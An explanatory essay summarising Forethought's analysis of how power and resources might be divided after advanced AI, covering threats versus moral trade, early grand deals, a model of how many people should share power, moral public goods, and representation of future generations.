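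Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he pays, he will probably wish she had never been involved. In a moral trade, by contrast, both sides prefer the trade to having no contact.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could undo most of the good in a divided future. On a view that gives the harm done with a unit of resources a hundred times the weight of the good done with one, using 1 per cent of resources for harm more than cancels the good done by the other 99 per cent. People with sound values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose their resources to ruthless people. Forethought thinks that preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice but doubts whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably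 did so. A bargaining rule could ignore threats when setting the fallbacks, but somebody would have to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade.

Rivals may find it easier to agree before they know who will be stronger. The online discussion *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers a proposal for such early agreements about the outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence. If each side has an even chance of ending up with 10 points or 2, a guaranteed 6 has the same expected score. The deal is better than waiting if the contest would be destructive, or if each side values the first few points more than the last. One participant worries that two powers that keep competing as they settle space might still go to war or threaten each other, and would rather the United States and China built a single system together. A joint system would reduce that danger but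 could make it harder for either side to leave.

### How many people should hold power

None of these procedures gives anything to an ideal that no participant supports. If a small group takes control, views that no member holds will probably get nothing, however fairly the members treat one another. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should share power, assuming they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do today.

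The estimate assumes that there is one correct moral view and that, on this view, value rises in proportion to resources. "Bodhisattvas" are the rare people who would discover the view and devote themselves to it. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and "easygoers" care mainly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. If people buy space at auction, the bodhisattvas and rivals will divide the distant galaxies between them, because few others want those galaxies. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom might be able to ruin everything.

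The table shows the model's results with one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people, first with no destroyers and then with one in every million.

| People who share power | Expected share of possible value, no destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

At first, each additional person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once there are plenty of people, the rivals' share stops the total from rising, and the chance of a destroyer matters more. Forethought puts the best number of people at roughly 10,000 to a million, but suspects the true answer is higher because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it.

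The figures depend on guesses. Forethought estimates that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva, and it considers it somewhat unlikely that a single destroyer could ruin everything. The model is more convincing for small numbers of rulers than for large ones. A hundred rulers would also have to argue with equals, whereas a single ruler can listen to flatterers, and this should improve their judgement. A hundred officials from the same government would benefit less, because they would probably think alike.

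If A and B really have no ranking, there may be no correct view for a bodhisattva to discover. Diversity would still matter, but now because people committed to each ideal would be present to claim a share of the future for it.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Dividing everything can also leave everyone worse off than if they cooperated. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else values. They also value happy civilisations, wherever they are, but value a galaxy of these only a thousandth as much. Acting separately, each makes copies. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each would lose a galaxy worth 1 to them and gain a million galaxies worth 0.001 each, or 1,000 in total.

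Forethought calls such a widely valued thing a moral public good. In this model, if each person values the shared good *m* times as much as their private one, people gain by switching together only if there are at least 1/*m* of them. When *m* is 0.001, a thousand parties would just break even, so a deal between two could never work. This is another argument for spreading power widely.

But each person does even better if everyone else switches and they don't. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs, but a single refusal would stop it from taking effect. If each of a million people were 99.9999 per cent likely to sign, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that all of them did. If the contract needed only nine-tenths of them, each person would be tempted to leave the signing to others. People who could change their own values might even stop caring about the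 shared good so that nobody would ask them to contribute to it.

Forethought's preferred solution is a government that can tax people to pay for shared goods they vote for. Nozick's framework rules this out, since he denied that a central authority may force one community to support another. The disagreement is partly about rights, and more shared goods would not have changed his mind. People who accept his view would have to rely on voluntary contributions, which Forethought expects would pay for far fewer of these goods.

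Spreading power can do harm without such coordination. If every person wants a palace before giving anything to a shared cause, a million people with equal power will build a million palaces first, whereas a dictator will build one. Coordination may also achieve little if people give a fixed part of their income to good causes regardless of how much good their donations do, which is roughly how they behave today. People might also pool their resources for a bad cause, such as punishing wrongdoers cruelly or keeping most of space empty.

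The best deal for each person may not include everybody. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to the world. A deal among a billion fellow citizens is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as a deal among all ten billion people alive. The world could end up divided into several large blocs, each funding its own ideal, with little that all of them value.

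### People who are not yet born

Nearly everyone who will live in a divided future is missing from the negotiations. Some governments have tried to represent future people. Wales appointed a Future Generations Commissioner in 2016, and Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 but let it lapse after about five years. A commissioner can plausibly claim that later generations will want clean water and peace, but will find it much harder to say whether they will prefer A or B. Children who grow up in A may come to value comfort, and those in B independence, so the division will help to create the preferences that a representative is supposed to report.

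Giving each side influence in proportion to the population it plans doesn't solve this. A's supporters could plan for 90 billion people and claim nine-tenths of the resources, which would give B's supporters a strong reason to plan for more. The parties are bargaining partly over how many people will exist, so that number cannot also settle how much each party deserves.

The negotiators could leave part of the decision to their successors, for example by giving 40 per cent of the resources to A and 40 per cent to B and holding back the rest. If later generations divide the reserve evenly, the final scores are still 6 each, minus whatever the reserve would have produced in the meantime. If they discover that only welfare matters, they can put the whole reserve into A and raise the welfare score from 6 to 6.8. Somebody has to guard the reserve until they decide, and both sides will be tempted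 to take it early.

A right to move between A and B would give later generations more direct influence, because they could change the division by leaving. But the founders would have to protect that right in both A and B, and people in A would have the least power to defend it.
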